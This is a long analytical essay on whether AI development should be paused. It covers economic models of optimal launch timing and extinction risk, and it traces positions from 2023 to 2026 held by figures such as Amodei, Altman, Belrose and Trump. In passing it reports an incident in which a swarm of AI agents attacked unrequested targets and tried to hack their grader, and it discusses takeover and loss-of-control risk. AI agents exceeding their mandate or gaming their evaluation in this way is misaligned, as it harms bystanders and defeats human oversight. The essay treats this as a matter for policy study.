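Bostrom cites a simple model by Damon Binder, from 2021, that includes those other dangers. Let $h$ be the background hazard, which here means the yearly chance that something other than advanced AI destroys humanity or ruins its prospects for good. As in Bostrom's own model, the catastrophe probability starts at $p_0$ and falls at a rate $r$. If developers launch superintelligence after $t$ years, humanity comes through with probability

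$$P(t) = e^{-ht}\left(1-p_0e^{-rt}\right)$$

The first factor is the chance of surviving the wait, and the second is the chance that the launch succeeds. The model assumes that a successful launch ends the other dangers, and it gives no weight to anything except humanity's survival. Waiting is worthwhile until the catastrophe probability has fallen to

$$\frac{h}{h+r}$$

To illustrate with numbers that are not Binder's, suppose the background hazard is 0.1% a year and launching today would carry a 10% risk, which falls by 5% a year. The best time to launch is in 33 years, when the risk has fallen to about 2%. Waiting until then raises humanity's chance of survival from 90% to about 95%.

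With the same 10% and 5%, Bostrom's basic model implies that people alive today should want an immediate launch, because the risk is already below the model's threshold of about 32%.

The two answers differ by 33 years because they assign different risks to waiting another year. For the average person in Bostrom's model, the risk is a 2.5% chance of dying. On the impersonal view, it is a 0.1% chance that humanity is lost, because when individuals die, others are born. How long people live after a success explains little of the difference. Bostrom's threshold is $(m_0-m_1)/(m_0+r)$. If success made people immortal, $m_1$ would be zero, and the threshold would rise only from 32% to 33%. The formula would then be the same as Binder's, except that it would contain each person's yearly risk of death where his contains humanity's. People who agree on every fact about AI could still disagree about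 whether to launch now or in the 2050s.

At today's rate, about two billion people would die during the 33-year wait, many of whom a successful launch might have saved. The wait would raise humanity's chance of survival by five percentage points, and five percent of the people now alive is about 400 million. Anyone who favours the wait in this example must therefore care a great deal about people who don't exist yet.

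The decision-maker may also consider a different hazard. Under the same formula, a government that sees a 1% chance each year of being destroyed in a war would accept a catastrophe probability of up to about 17%. It would therefore launch at 10%, even though humanity as a whole would do better to wait.

### How dangerous is the world without advanced AI?

The most solid estimate covers only natural dangers such as asteroids and supervolcanoes. Andrew Snyder-Beattie and colleagues (2019) put the chance of human extinction from natural causes at less than one in 870,000 a year, using the long record of natural catastrophes and of how long other mammal species last. No such record exists for nuclear weapons or engineered viruses. People have lived with nuclear weapons for only about 80 years, and their survival so far is consistent with a yearly hazard anywhere from almost zero to more than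 1%.

Economists commonly use 0.1% a year for the risk of human extinction. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, take the figure from Nicholas Stern's review of the economics of climate change. Stern thought the only good reason to discount the welfare of later generations was that they might never exist. He assumed, without measuring it, that the chance of this was 0.1% a year, which implies a nearly 10% chance that humanity ends within a century.

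In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord puts total existential risk over the next century at about one in six and the risk from unaligned AI at about one in ten, which leaves slightly less than 0.1% a year for everything else. Ord presents these numbers as his own judgements. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, *superforecasters*, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, gave a median 1% chance of human extinction by 2100. Since that includes extinction by AI, it implies a background hazard of at most about 0.013% a year. But their record comes from questions that resolved within months or a few years, and nobody has a track record of predicting extinction.

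The table shows what these numbers do to the example in which the catastrophe probability starts at 10% and falls by 5% a year.

| Background hazard per year | Basis | Best delay | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 870,000 | Upper bound for natural dangers | 168 years | 0.002% |
| 0.013% | Superforecasters, including AI | 73 years | 0.3% |
| 0.1% | Stern, and roughly Ord | 33 years | 2% |
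| 0.5% | None; for comparison | 2 years | 9% |

So even people who agree about AI and about future generations could reasonably differ by decades on the best delay. Bostrom expects the hazard to rise during the wait as powerful technologies other than AI emerge, which would favour an earlier launch. But if the hazard rises mainly because AI helps people design viruses, pausing frontier AI would slow the rise.

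All these estimates of the best delay assume that a successful launch ends the other dangers. Bostrom thinks an aligned superintelligence could warn leaders about the consequences of their decisions, help them coordinate to avoid war and counter new bioweapons. If he is right, this may be a better argument that advanced AI is necessary than the ones about medicine or wealth. At a constant hazard of 0.1% a year, humanity has about an even chance of lasting another 700 years and is certain to be destroyed eventually. If nothing but superintelligence could bring the hazard close to zero, people would need it at some point, however risky it was.

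The argument shows that humanity needs protection, but superintelligence is only one possible source of it. Better vaccines, early detection of new diseases and fewer nuclear warheads would also lower the hazard. And a successful launch might not make the world safe, since people could use aligned systems to fight each other. If the launch only halved the background hazard, the delay that gives humanity the longest expected future would grow from 33 years to 46 in the main example.

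### Can faster growth shorten the dangerous period?

In 2020, Aschenbrenner suggested that humanity might be in a "time of perils", when it is advanced enough to destroy itself but not yet rich enough to spend much on safety. Faster growth would increase the danger at first but get people through this period sooner. He added that if risk grows quickly with the size of the economy and research becomes much less productive, catastrophe may be unavoidable.

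He later developed the argument with the economist Philip Trammell. In the simplest version of their 2024 model, the yearly hazard $\delta$ depends only on the level of technology $A$. Adding up the hazard over all future years gives the same total as adding it up over all levels of technology:

$$\int_0^\infty \delta(A_t)\,dt = \int_{A_0}^{\infty}\frac{\delta(A)}{\dot A}\,dA$$

Here $\dot A$ is the speed of technological progress. Doubling it halves the time people spend at each level of technology and so halves the risk they face there. If technology never becomes safe enough, catastrophe is certain at any speed. Otherwise, faster progress improves the chance of survival.

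Stopping forever would be fatal, because even a small yearly hazard adds up. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine repeatedly resetting the world to 1924. The yearly hazard might be much lower at first, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs of the 20th century each time, and eventually one of them would end in disaster.

This doesn't explain why advanced technology would ever become safe. They answer that people buy more safety as they get richer, because an extra dollar matters less to them and staying alive to enjoy their money matters more. The yearly hazard would therefore follow what economists call a *Kuznets curve*, rising and then falling as some kinds of pollution do when countries industrialise. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) calls the turning point a "pivot to safety".

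The result depends on three assumptions. The economic gains from new technology must be large enough that spending all of them on safety would lower the hazard. The value of extra consumption must fall fairly quickly as people get richer. And a planner must choose the best balance between consumption and safety, though the planner needn't care much about the distant future.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner simulate a world in which the hazard is 0.1% today, peaks in about 25 years and then declines. In that world, humanity has about a 65% chance of avoiding a self-made catastrophe forever. A sudden ten-year jump in technology would raise that chance by about 0.7 percentage points.

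For AI, that gain is small compared with what ten years of safety research might achieve. In the example above, which has the same background hazard, the research would lower the probability of catastrophe from 10% to about 6%. If the technology that produces the growth is itself the main hazard, a few extra percentage points of risk from rushing it would easily cancel the benefit of getting past the other dangers sooner.

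The simplest model also assumes that danger comes from *having* a technology, while much of the danger of superintelligence may come from introducing it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this *transition risk* and find that acceleration then has no clear effect on total risk. If each new technology carries a fixed risk, like one pull of the trigger in Russian roulette, going faster only makes the same risks come sooner. But if doubling the speed more than doubles the yearly hazard, perhaps because developers have less time to test, going faster raises the total risk unless better policy makes up for it.

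They find that good policy often would, because people facing more danger at once would sacrifice more for safety. But this version assumes that one precaution can protect against many simultaneous experiments, as monitoring sewage for new viruses does. That assumption seems less likely to hold for alignment, where each new system may need its own tests. They don't claim to have studied transition risk thoroughly.

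Another of their examples comes close to the case for a pause. In it, safety improves over time at a rate that faster technology can't increase, so a large enough acceleration of technology reduces the chance of long-term survival to zero.

Their main result is also about speeding up all technology together, whereas a pause in frontier AI would slow one technology while vaccines and disease monitoring went ahead. They accept that steering technologies in this way may work better than changing the overall speed. *AI acceleration*, a newsletter post whose full title calls acceleration "the solution to AI risk", uses their paper to argue that faster may be safer. But the paper doesn't show this for AI in particular, and its authors say it isn't an argument against regulating risky technologies.

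Actual policy is also far from the best possible. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite Ord's estimate that the world spent about $100 million on reducing existential risk in 2020, though they think it omits a lot, such as the cost of regulation. In a lecture published by the Australian Treasury (2026), the economist and politician Andrew Leigh argues that governments and markets are likely to underinvest in reducing extinction risk because most of the benefit goes to other countries and later generations. Carl Shulman made a deeper objection in 2019, in the discussion of *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a forum post about an early draft. He argued that countries build dangerous weapons because they fear being conquered, and that they may do so however rich they are. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, raise a problem specific to AI. People may lock in a system's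 values before they recognise the danger, in which case wealth would come too late to help.

The revised version of *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) claims that the growth rate that minimises risk is "typically positive and may easily be high". This implies that growth can also be too fast. It is a good argument against permanent stagnation, but we can infer little from it about whether pausing one technology for a few years would help.

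### How much risk is growth worth?

So far growth has mattered only because it affects survival. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023; journal version 2024), Jones asks how much extinction risk people should accept to become richer. He imagines an AI that makes consumption grow by 10% a year but has a 1% chance of killing everyone each year people use it. They can turn it off at any time and keep their gains.

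In the United States, a typical estimate of the value of a year of life is $250,000, about six times what the average person consumes in a year. A 1% chance of losing that year is therefore equivalent to losing 6% of a year's consumption. Since the AI adds 10% to consumption, people should use it. If the yearly risk is 2%, the expected loss is 12%, and they should turn it off immediately. So the decision can change within a range of risks that nobody can rule out, and Jones says the 1% and 2% figures are "completely made up".

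As people get richer, each year of life becomes more valuable relative to their consumption. In the 1% case, they should turn the AI off once a year of life is worth ten times what they consume in a year. How soon that happens depends on $\gamma$, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses value. When consumption doubles, the value of another dollar falls to half if $\gamma$ is 1, to a quarter if it is 2 and to an eighth if it is 3.

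| $\gamma$ | Best time to run the AI | Growth in consumption | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 years | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 years | 57% | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 years | 27% | 2% |

When $\gamma$ is more than 1, there is a limit to how good consumption can make life. If $\gamma$ is 2, even infinite wealth would make a year of life only a sixth better than the average American's is now, which is hardly worth a large risk of death. Poorer people have more to gain, so with the same $\gamma$, someone who consumes half as much as the average American should start using the AI at any yearly risk below 4%, while the average American should refuse if the risk is above 1.7%.

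Trammell and Aschenbrenner treat 1.5 as a central estimate of $\gamma$. In Jones's model, that value would mean running the AI for about eight years, at a total risk of about 8%. But economists estimate $\gamma$ from how people behave when their incomes or the risks they face change by modest amounts, and nobody has observed a population become 55 times richer within a lifetime. The upper limit may also rise as people invent new things to buy, such as antibiotics, which a medieval king couldn't have bought with any amount of gold.

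### Longer lives and later generations

Jones's other model is closer to the choice about superintelligence. A society either adopts AI now, accepting a one-time risk of extinction, or never adopts it. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. The next table gives the highest risk worth taking.

| $\gamma$ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and half the death rate |
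|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 27% |

In these models, halving the death rate justifies far more risk than infinite wealth does, unless $\gamma$ is close to 1. Extra consumption quickly loses value as people get richer, but extra years of life keep their value, and those years are what people would lose in an extinction.

Caring about future generations can either lower or raise the tolerable risk of an AI catastrophe. If AI only makes people richer, the tolerable risk falls toward zero as the planner gives more weight to the future, because a catastrophe would destroy more value. But if AI also halves the death rate, the tolerable risk rises to about 91% in one of Jones's examples, even when $\gamma$ is 2 or 3. This is because all later generations would live longer too, and since he holds the birth rate fixed, the population would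 grow faster forever. In another example, the same number of people are born each year, so the population doesn't grow forever. If AI doubles how long they live, a planner who doesn't discount the future would accept a risk of up to 50%.

The 91% is the highest risk worth taking when the only alternative is *never* having the longer lives, just as Bostrom's 97% was. It is compatible with Bostrom's conclusion that anyone who cares about the far future should put safety first, because the same planner would accept much less risk if waiting made AI safer. If the catastrophe probability fell by 5% a year, a rough calculation suggests the planner should wait until it reached about 9%, which would take more than 40 years from a starting risk of 90%.

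Jones notes that it may be best to delay using AI until safety research can't lower the risk further. He also points out that his models treat a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. Many people think extinction is worse and would accept less risk than his tables suggest.

### What a pause does to the calculation

Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, extends Jones's model of an AI that people can turn off by adding ordinary growth of 2% a year when the AI is off and the option of pausing first to make it safer. Ordinary growth makes the gamble of running the AI less attractive. With $\gamma$ close to 1, 10% growth when the AI is on and a yearly risk of 1%, the best length of time to run it falls from 37 years to 15. In some cases it falls to zero.

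Houlden then considers a six-month pause before people start using an AI that produces 30% growth and carries a yearly extinction risk of 1%. He assumes the pause lowers this risk to either 0.95% or 0.9%. In most of his cases, the pause does slightly more harm than good because it delays the growth. It helps only when extra consumption loses its value slowly and either the planner discounts the future very little or the pause lowers the risk to 0.9%. The benefit can reach about 3.3% of the total value of the future, while the losses are around 0.4%.

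When he lets the planner choose the length of the pause, the best lengths include 5 years, which lowers the yearly risk to 0.6%, and 13 years, which lowers it to 0.27%. A lower discount rate makes the best pause much longer. His original results suggested that a pause was seldom worthwhile, but in August 2025 he reported an error in the code. The program had sometimes stopped at a choice that was better than similar ones but not the best overall. With the corrected code, some pause is best in more cases, so the original table is not good evidence against pausing.

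As Houlden also says, waiting alone doesn't make AI safer, so someone has to do the research. In a follow-up, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) asks what that research would be worth. American policymakers value a life at about $10 million, so removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's output per person. If the risk is spread over two decades, spending 5% of GDP a year could be justified, provided the money reduces the risk. He compares this with Covid, when the United States gave up about 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%. In most of the scenarios he considers, Jones finds that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified even if future generations count for nothing.

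People who disagree about future generations can therefore agree on spending more on research, which could replace some of the waiting. In the example with a 10% catastrophe probability and a 0.1% background hazard, suppose that better funding doubled the rate at which the risk fell, from 5% to 10% a year. The best delay would shrink from 33 years to 23, and the risk at launch from about 2% to about 1%.

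## Who has argued against a pause, and how have their positions changed?

People who have argued against a pause give reasons ranging from a belief that technological growth is good in itself to a fear that a halt would make AI more dangerous. Hardly any of them argued their case by calculating how long a delay should be. Some now want to slow AI development, though they still reject a pause.

### The first replies

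The Future of Life Institute's call for a six-month halt in March 2023 annoyed two groups of AI researchers who agree on little else.

Andrew Ng, who co-founded the Google Brain research team, called the moratorium "a terrible idea". He expected better models to help people in education, health care and food production. He also thought that only governments could stop every team from training larger models, and that they would set a terrible precedent by halting technologies they didn't understand.

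In April he and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made their case in an online broadcast. LeCun was happy for governments to regulate products that reach the public, but saw no point in regulating research, which he argued produces the knowledge people need to make the technology safer. He also thought it premature to discuss the safety of human-level AI when nobody had a blueprint for it, and asked how anyone could design seat belts for a car that didn't exist.

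LeCun's distinction between research and products works well for most technologies, since a drug that never leaves the laboratory can't hurt patients. But AI systems that can act on their own can cause harm even during testing, as the attack on Hugging Face showed.

The second group was Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. The open letter cited their influential 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models, and they disliked how the letter used the paper. In a joint statement they wrote that "the harms from so-called AI are real and present" and result from what people and companies do. They listed the exploitation of workers, the taking of data, a flood of synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few hands. They thought the letter's talk of powerful digital minds distracted readers from these harms and added to the hype about AI. They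 wanted laws to make companies disclose their training data and answer for what their systems produce.

These four do not defend rapid development anywhere in their statement, though people often count them among the opponents of a pause. A company that had to document its data and take responsibility for every output would probably release models more slowly. They rejected the signatories' reason for stopping. They had a point, because halting the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 would not have helped the people whose work or data had gone into GPT-4.

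The heads of the leading AI companies mostly stayed out of the first debate over a pause. Altman said the letter calling for one lacked technical nuance about where a pause was needed. In May 2023 he, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, like pandemics and nuclear war. None of the three had signed the letter. Elon Musk had signed it in the same month he registered his own AI company, xAI.

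### Growth as an end in itself

Ng and LeCun valued AI for what people could do with it. *Effective accelerationists* (e/acc) go further and treat the growth of technology and intelligence as good in itself. The movement began on Twitter in 2022. Its name plays on effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good and has many members who worry about AI. The best-known founder of e/acc posted as Beff Jezos until Forbes identified him in December 2023 as Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who runs a company developing AI hardware.

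The founders base their argument on physics. They borrow from the biophysicist Jeremy England the idea that matter tends to arrange itself in ways that absorb energy from its surroundings and dissipate it. They see life, then intelligence, then markets as arrangements that are each better at this than the last. They conclude that a civilisation that keeps growing and getting smarter is following what they call the "will of the universe", and that people should help it do so. They say they have no special loyalty to biological minds, so machines could continue this growth in place of humans.

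The argument does not justify the word "should". Even if matter does tend to behave this way, that is no reason to help it along, just as iron's tendency to rust is no reason to leave a bicycle in the rain. It is also no reason to hurry. Bostrom's calculation about settling the stars shows that someone who wants as much intelligence as possible over billions of years loses almost nothing by waiting a decade.

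The movement's indifference to biology explains why warnings about extinction don't persuade its strictest members. If machines replaced humanity and went on growing, they could count that as a success, while most people would consider it the worst thing that had ever happened. No new fact about AI would settle this disagreement.

Many people who put "e/acc" next to their names online probably meant something much milder, such as that people should build more and regulators should interfere less. Andreessen listed Beff Jezos among the "patron saints" of his manifesto, but most of his own arguments are about human welfare. In November 2023 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, proposed a variant called d/acc. The *d* stands mainly for defence, because he wanted people to speed up protective technologies, such as vaccines and secure software, rather than technology in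 general.

### Safety researchers against a pause

Some people who work on the dangers of AI oppose a pause. In September 2023 the Effective Altruism Forum, a website where many people in that field write, held a debate on the question. Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause, argued for taking the case to the public. Nora Belrose, then a researcher at the nonprofit laboratory EleutherAI, wrote the most discussed essay against a pause.

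Belrose first argued that governments don't normally pause new technologies, so people who want a moratorium have to show that its benefits would clearly outweigh its drawbacks. *Big Picture AI Safety*, an interview study from the research nonprofit FAR AI, summarises the three reasons she then gave for thinking that a pause would increase the danger: researchers would have only weak models to study, progress would be more likely to jump when the pause ended, and work would move underground.

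Later that year, Belrose and Quintin Pope argued that AI is easy to control because developers can inspect and modify a network however they like. They put the chance of a catastrophic AI takeover at about 1%. With a starting risk that low, even Bostrom's basic model recommends no delay, so Belrose didn't need her three reasons to oppose a pause. They were for readers who thought the danger much greater, and those readers can weigh them even if they reject her low estimate of the risk.

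The contributors' concerns varied. Pope worried about the concentration of power, while Matthew Barnett worried about what enforcing an indefinite pause would require. Barnett later co-founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work.

*Big Picture AI Safety* is based on interviews with 17 safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024. The questions included whether the AI safety movement had made any big mistakes. Three experts, including Belrose, said that advocating a pause was bad, and one supported a pause. The other 13 didn't necessarily disagree with either side, because the interviewer didn't raise every subject with everyone. According to the study, its sample isn't representative. Everyone in it took existential risk from AI at least somewhat seriously, and nobody from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute was available.

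The study is therefore useless for estimating how many safety researchers oppose a pause. It does show some reasons people disliked pause campaigns. Four interviewees thought some advocates pushed views that were too extreme or strange, and the study cites protests by the campaign group PauseAI as an example of what could put people off. Ben Cottier warned that regulation might slow careful countries and let a reckless one reach AGI first. He also worried about polarisation because he thought nothing gets done once an issue divides people into camps.

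Another interviewee, Evan Hubinger, defended earlier theoretical safety research by saying that there had been no capable general-purpose models to experiment on. By the time of the interview, he thought the best work was all empirical because the models had become so much smarter. If he was right, a year of research was worth more in 2023 than in 2019, and would presumably be worth still more in later years. His point came up again three years after the interview.

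### The argument reaches Washington

By 2025 opposition to slowing AI had become American government policy. Trump revoked the Biden administration's directive on AI oversight soon after taking office in January. In February his vice president, JD Vance, told a summit in Paris that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety". In July the administration published its AI Action Plan, which proposed ways to speed up innovation and reduce federal scrutiny.

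Altman moved the same way for a while. In 2023 he asked the Senate to create an agency to license the most powerful models. Two years later, when a senator asked him about requiring government approval for AI in advance, he said it would be "disastrous".

In October 2025, the Statement on Superintelligence demanded a consensus on safety before superintelligence was built. The US government was unfriendly to the idea. Dean Ball, who had helped write the AI Action Plan before leaving the White House, made one of the more careful objections. He thought researchers couldn't establish that superintelligence was safe unless somebody built it, so governments would presumably have to authorise a single institution to do so, giving it a monopoly on the most powerful technology in the world.

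Ball's objection is a serious problem for signatories who, like Bengio, hope to build superintelligence safely one day, because the sentence they signed doesn't specify who would build it. The objection doesn't apply to signatories who never want superintelligence, since they don't need an authorised builder. Ball later joined OpenAI and signed the employees' letter of July 2026.

### Amodei asks for time

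Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, is the clearest case of a leading developer changing his position. He writes that he feels the urgency of better medicine personally because he survived an early-stage cancer that doctors couldn't have treated fifty years ago. Even so, two things convinced him to slow down.

One was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about that summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build the next ones. The other was the attack on Hugging Face. A swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and had tried to hack the program grading them. The damage was small, but Amodei worries that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers.

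He proposes three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. He committed Anthropic only to the first step. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he also wants to keep China from taking the lead in the meantime by restricting its access to advanced chips and protecting American models from theft.

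Amodei still thinks the 2023 calls for a pause "made little sense". He has always asked what anyone would do with the extra time. The models of 2023 couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive people to any great extent, so studying their alignment was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He says today's models offer almost endless insight.

This is close to Hubinger's point, and it is a good argument about laboratory research but a weaker one about everything else. The shared safety protocols that the 2023 letter called for needed lawyers, officials and negotiation more than capable models, and they resemble the first two steps that Amodei proposed three and a half years later.

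His rivals responded within a day or so. Altman agreed and promised to let evaluators into OpenAI on the same terms, while Musk replied "Dario is right", according to NDTV Profit's *'Whoever Wins AI Wins'*. Hassabis said the essay's approach was the right way forward and linked it to the industry standards body he had proposed in July, according to Reporter.gr's *Ο Τραμπ κόντρα στην έκκληση των ηγετών τεχνολογίας για επιβράδυνση της AI*. Altman wrote that progress would stay fast but should be slower, and that competition between American companies could never justify recklessness.

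Mark Zuckerberg was less enthusiastic. According to a September 2026 report by the Indian broadcaster ETV Bharat, he implied that the industry as a whole had no need to slow down and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its Muse models over safety and security concerns. He evidently thought that companies could make such decisions individually.

### Trump's refusal

Trump rejected the idea the next day. "Whoever wins AI wins," he told reporters in Ireland, adding that "negative forces" were warning about things that won't happen. On 14 September he phoned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who was speaking at a conference, and called the whole thing "a hoax", according to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*. Huang also thinks people exaggerate the risks of AI. Two weeks later Trump promised never to "stifle" AI and said of cooperation with China, "we're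 leading. Why would I want to do anything?", according to The Korea Times' *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution* (2026).

The answer to his question is that a country that is ahead has room to take precautions, while one that is behind would fall further behind by taking them. The more serious objection is that nobody can be sure how large the American lead is or how quickly China could close it.

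David Sacks, formerly Trump's chief adviser on AI, gave a different reason. He wrote that if Anthropic's unreleased models were frightening enough, the company should slow down and "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". Anthropic can slow work on its own models without permission. But Amodei was concerned about the speed of the whole industry, and a company that stops alone may lose its place to a less careful one. Competition law may also forbid companies to agree on a slower pace, so Amodei asked the government for a limited exemption.

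The administration will evidently halt a particular model it considers dangerous, though it refuses to slow the field because of models that don't exist yet. In June 2026 it banned two of Anthropic's models for a couple of weeks because it feared people could get around their cybersecurity safeguards. It had to rely on export control law, since the United States has no law written for AI safety. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement with AI companies that autumn, even recommended steps similar to embedded evaluators, according to Amodei.

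Congress did little. Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker of the House, said companies were responsible for making their products safe and criticised the idea that Congress should act. Hakeem Jeffries, the leading Democrat in the House, accused Republicans of failing to protect the public. Senator Bernie Sanders, who had introduced a bill to ban superintelligent AI, thought Amodei's request was too weak. He urged Trump and Xi Jinping to halt advanced AI development, arguing that someone racing towards a cliff should brake rather than ease off the accelerator.

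### Slower, but still no pause

Amodei and Altman both went further on 30 November. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes five principles for a federal law, including speed limits to prevent AI from improving itself without human involvement. As a first step, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research that makes later models more capable. It also delayed training its next major model by at least six weeks.

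He still calls pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", because he believes that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that its benefits are great, and that it can be built safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely.

In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi points out that these reasons don't all apply to the same pause. The first counts only against a pause that China doesn't join. If that is Amodei's main objection, he should say that he would welcome a pause that included everyone. If he would oppose even that, he is relying on the other two reasons, and thezvi complains that Amodei doesn't explain why he thinks AI can be built safely.

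The benefits of AI are not much of a reason to oppose a pause either, given that Amodei himself proposes a slowdown. A slowdown that makes powerful AI arrive a year later delays the cures by a year, just as a one-year pause would. The difference is that safety researchers keep getting slightly better models to study during a slowdown, while during a pause they have only the existing ones. He may well think this difference is decisive, but then he and people who want a short pause disagree about how to use the time, not about whether AI is too valuable to delay.

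Eli Lifland, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, disagrees with him more deeply in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026). He thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China. He therefore wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, to buy time and show China that it is serious, and then to try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China seemed determined to race regardless, he would resume development, but only as fast as necessary to avoid losing.

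In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) finds the 14-day waiting period almost laughable. He had compared Amodei's September proposal to slowing a car from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He now thinks slowing to 85 would have been a more accurate comparison. If models are six generations away from a dangerous level of ability, as he optimistically assumes, the waiting periods would add up to 84 days. Amodei describes the rule as an experiment and a small first step, but it falls far short of the year or two that he said could greatly reduce the risk.

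Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, want to limit AI's ability instead of the speed of its development. Under their proposal, the industry would agree on how much smarter than people AI may become, and raise that limit as safety methods improve and people become more capable. They argue that humans could lose control even of a perfectly aligned system if it were far beyond their understanding. "I love technology, and I love technological acceleration, but I love people more," Altman wrote, as quoted in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

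The two men also wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gives up human control over the future, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*. They cannot, then, think that superintelligence is necessary whatever the consequences. But in the same post they called it "imperative to continue building smarter AI", according to Landymore (2026) in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*.

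### Who gains?

Many people would lose money if AI slowed down. Optimism about AI was the main cause of stock market gains over the previous year, according to AFP's *Slow the AI race?* (2026). Nvidia sells the chips that companies use to train larger models. Andreessen's investment firm, which owns stakes in many AI companies, helped start a political fund in 2025 to oppose candidates who favour strict AI laws. Brockman also backed the fund, which announced more than $100 million. LeCun worked for Meta when he defended unrestricted research.

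Critics also accuse the leading companies of the opposite, wanting limits to shut out rivals. Ng said in October 2023 that some large companies were stirring up fear of extinction to avoid competing with freely available models, and LeCun accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei of trying to capture the regulators. Sacks made the same charge against Anthropic in 2025 and 2026. He also said in 2026 that AI companies had a selfish reason to be careful, since they could face enormous liability if their products enabled a damaging cyberattack.

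Some financial evidence supports this suspicion. Világgazdaság's *Fordulóponthoz érkezett a mesterséges intelligencia?* (2026), a Hungarian market commentary, reports that Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, with only 27% of that going to serve paying customers. Training, research and free users took up much of the rest. Slower development could therefore make the company more profitable, with the least risk if its competitors slowed down too, because customers would then have no better model to switch to. Anthropic had also just gone public when Amodei published his second essay. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) dates the stock market listing to 19 November, eleven days before the essay.

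But an honest person who feared a race and knew that stopping alone wouldn't end it would also request a coordinated slowdown. A worried scientist and a would-be cartel would both ask for an exemption from competition law, so we can't infer the motive from the request. Trump and Sacks also disagree about whether regulation would serve the industry's interests. Trump asked when industry leaders had ever called for regulation that would bankrupt them, while Sacks thinks the rules would protect them.

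Money may not be the strongest motive. Häggström suspects that glory and ambition drive Amodei more than profit does. Safety researchers have interests of their own. Three experts in *Big Picture AI Safety* complained that their field was too close to the AI companies, where many of its members work. An employee may want the company to reach AGI first, and some former employees had signed contracts that permanently limited what they could say about the company. Campaigners for a pause have interests too, since they need donors and attention.

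None of this shows whether a pause is a good idea. A financial interest would not make Belrose's claim that researchers learn more from stronger models any more or less true. Barnett wrote his essay before his company existed, so the company can't be the reason he wrote it. Even if it were, readers would still have to judge whether his argument was right.

Motives matter more when people can't check a claim themselves. Only Anthropic and a few others can see what the newest models do before release, so people have to rely partly on Amodei's honesty when he warns about the next six to twelve months, and on a company's honesty when it says its models are safe. Outside evaluators could check both claims if they had enough access. Anthropic and OpenAI have begun to give them some, but thezvi reports that neither has yet given them the full access an employee has, partly because the companies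 have trade secrets to protect.

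## Would a pause make the arrival of advanced AI safer or more dangerous?

Supporters of a pause hope to give researchers time to make advanced AI safe. Some critics also want advanced AI to be safe but think a pause would defeat that aim, even if every company and country obeyed. They argue that AI would improve too suddenly once the pause ended, and that researchers and the public would learn too little while it lasted.

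### Would AI leap forward when a pause ended?

AI improves because developers use more chips, better chips and better algorithms. If a pause stops only the training of frontier models, the chips and algorithms may keep improving, and developers could use several years of improvements at once when the pause ends. This is the overhang argument, and Nora Belrose's *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023) relies on it heavily. Belrose believes almost all the risk of a catastrophe from misaligned AI comes from sudden jumps. When each system is only slightly stronger than the last, people can notice what goes wrong, correct it, and use older, well-tested systems to help. After a large jump, they may get only one try.

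From 2006 to 2021, the computing power that a dollar could buy doubled every two and a half years. Belrose calculated that if this trend continued, a dollar would buy developers at least 16 times as much after a ten-year pause.

AI progress also comes from buying more chips and improving algorithms. The research organisation Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power used to train frontier models was growing four- to fivefold a year, because companies were buying more chips as well as better ones. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), by Anson Ho and colleagues, estimated that better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. Both estimates are rough, and the pace may have changed since.

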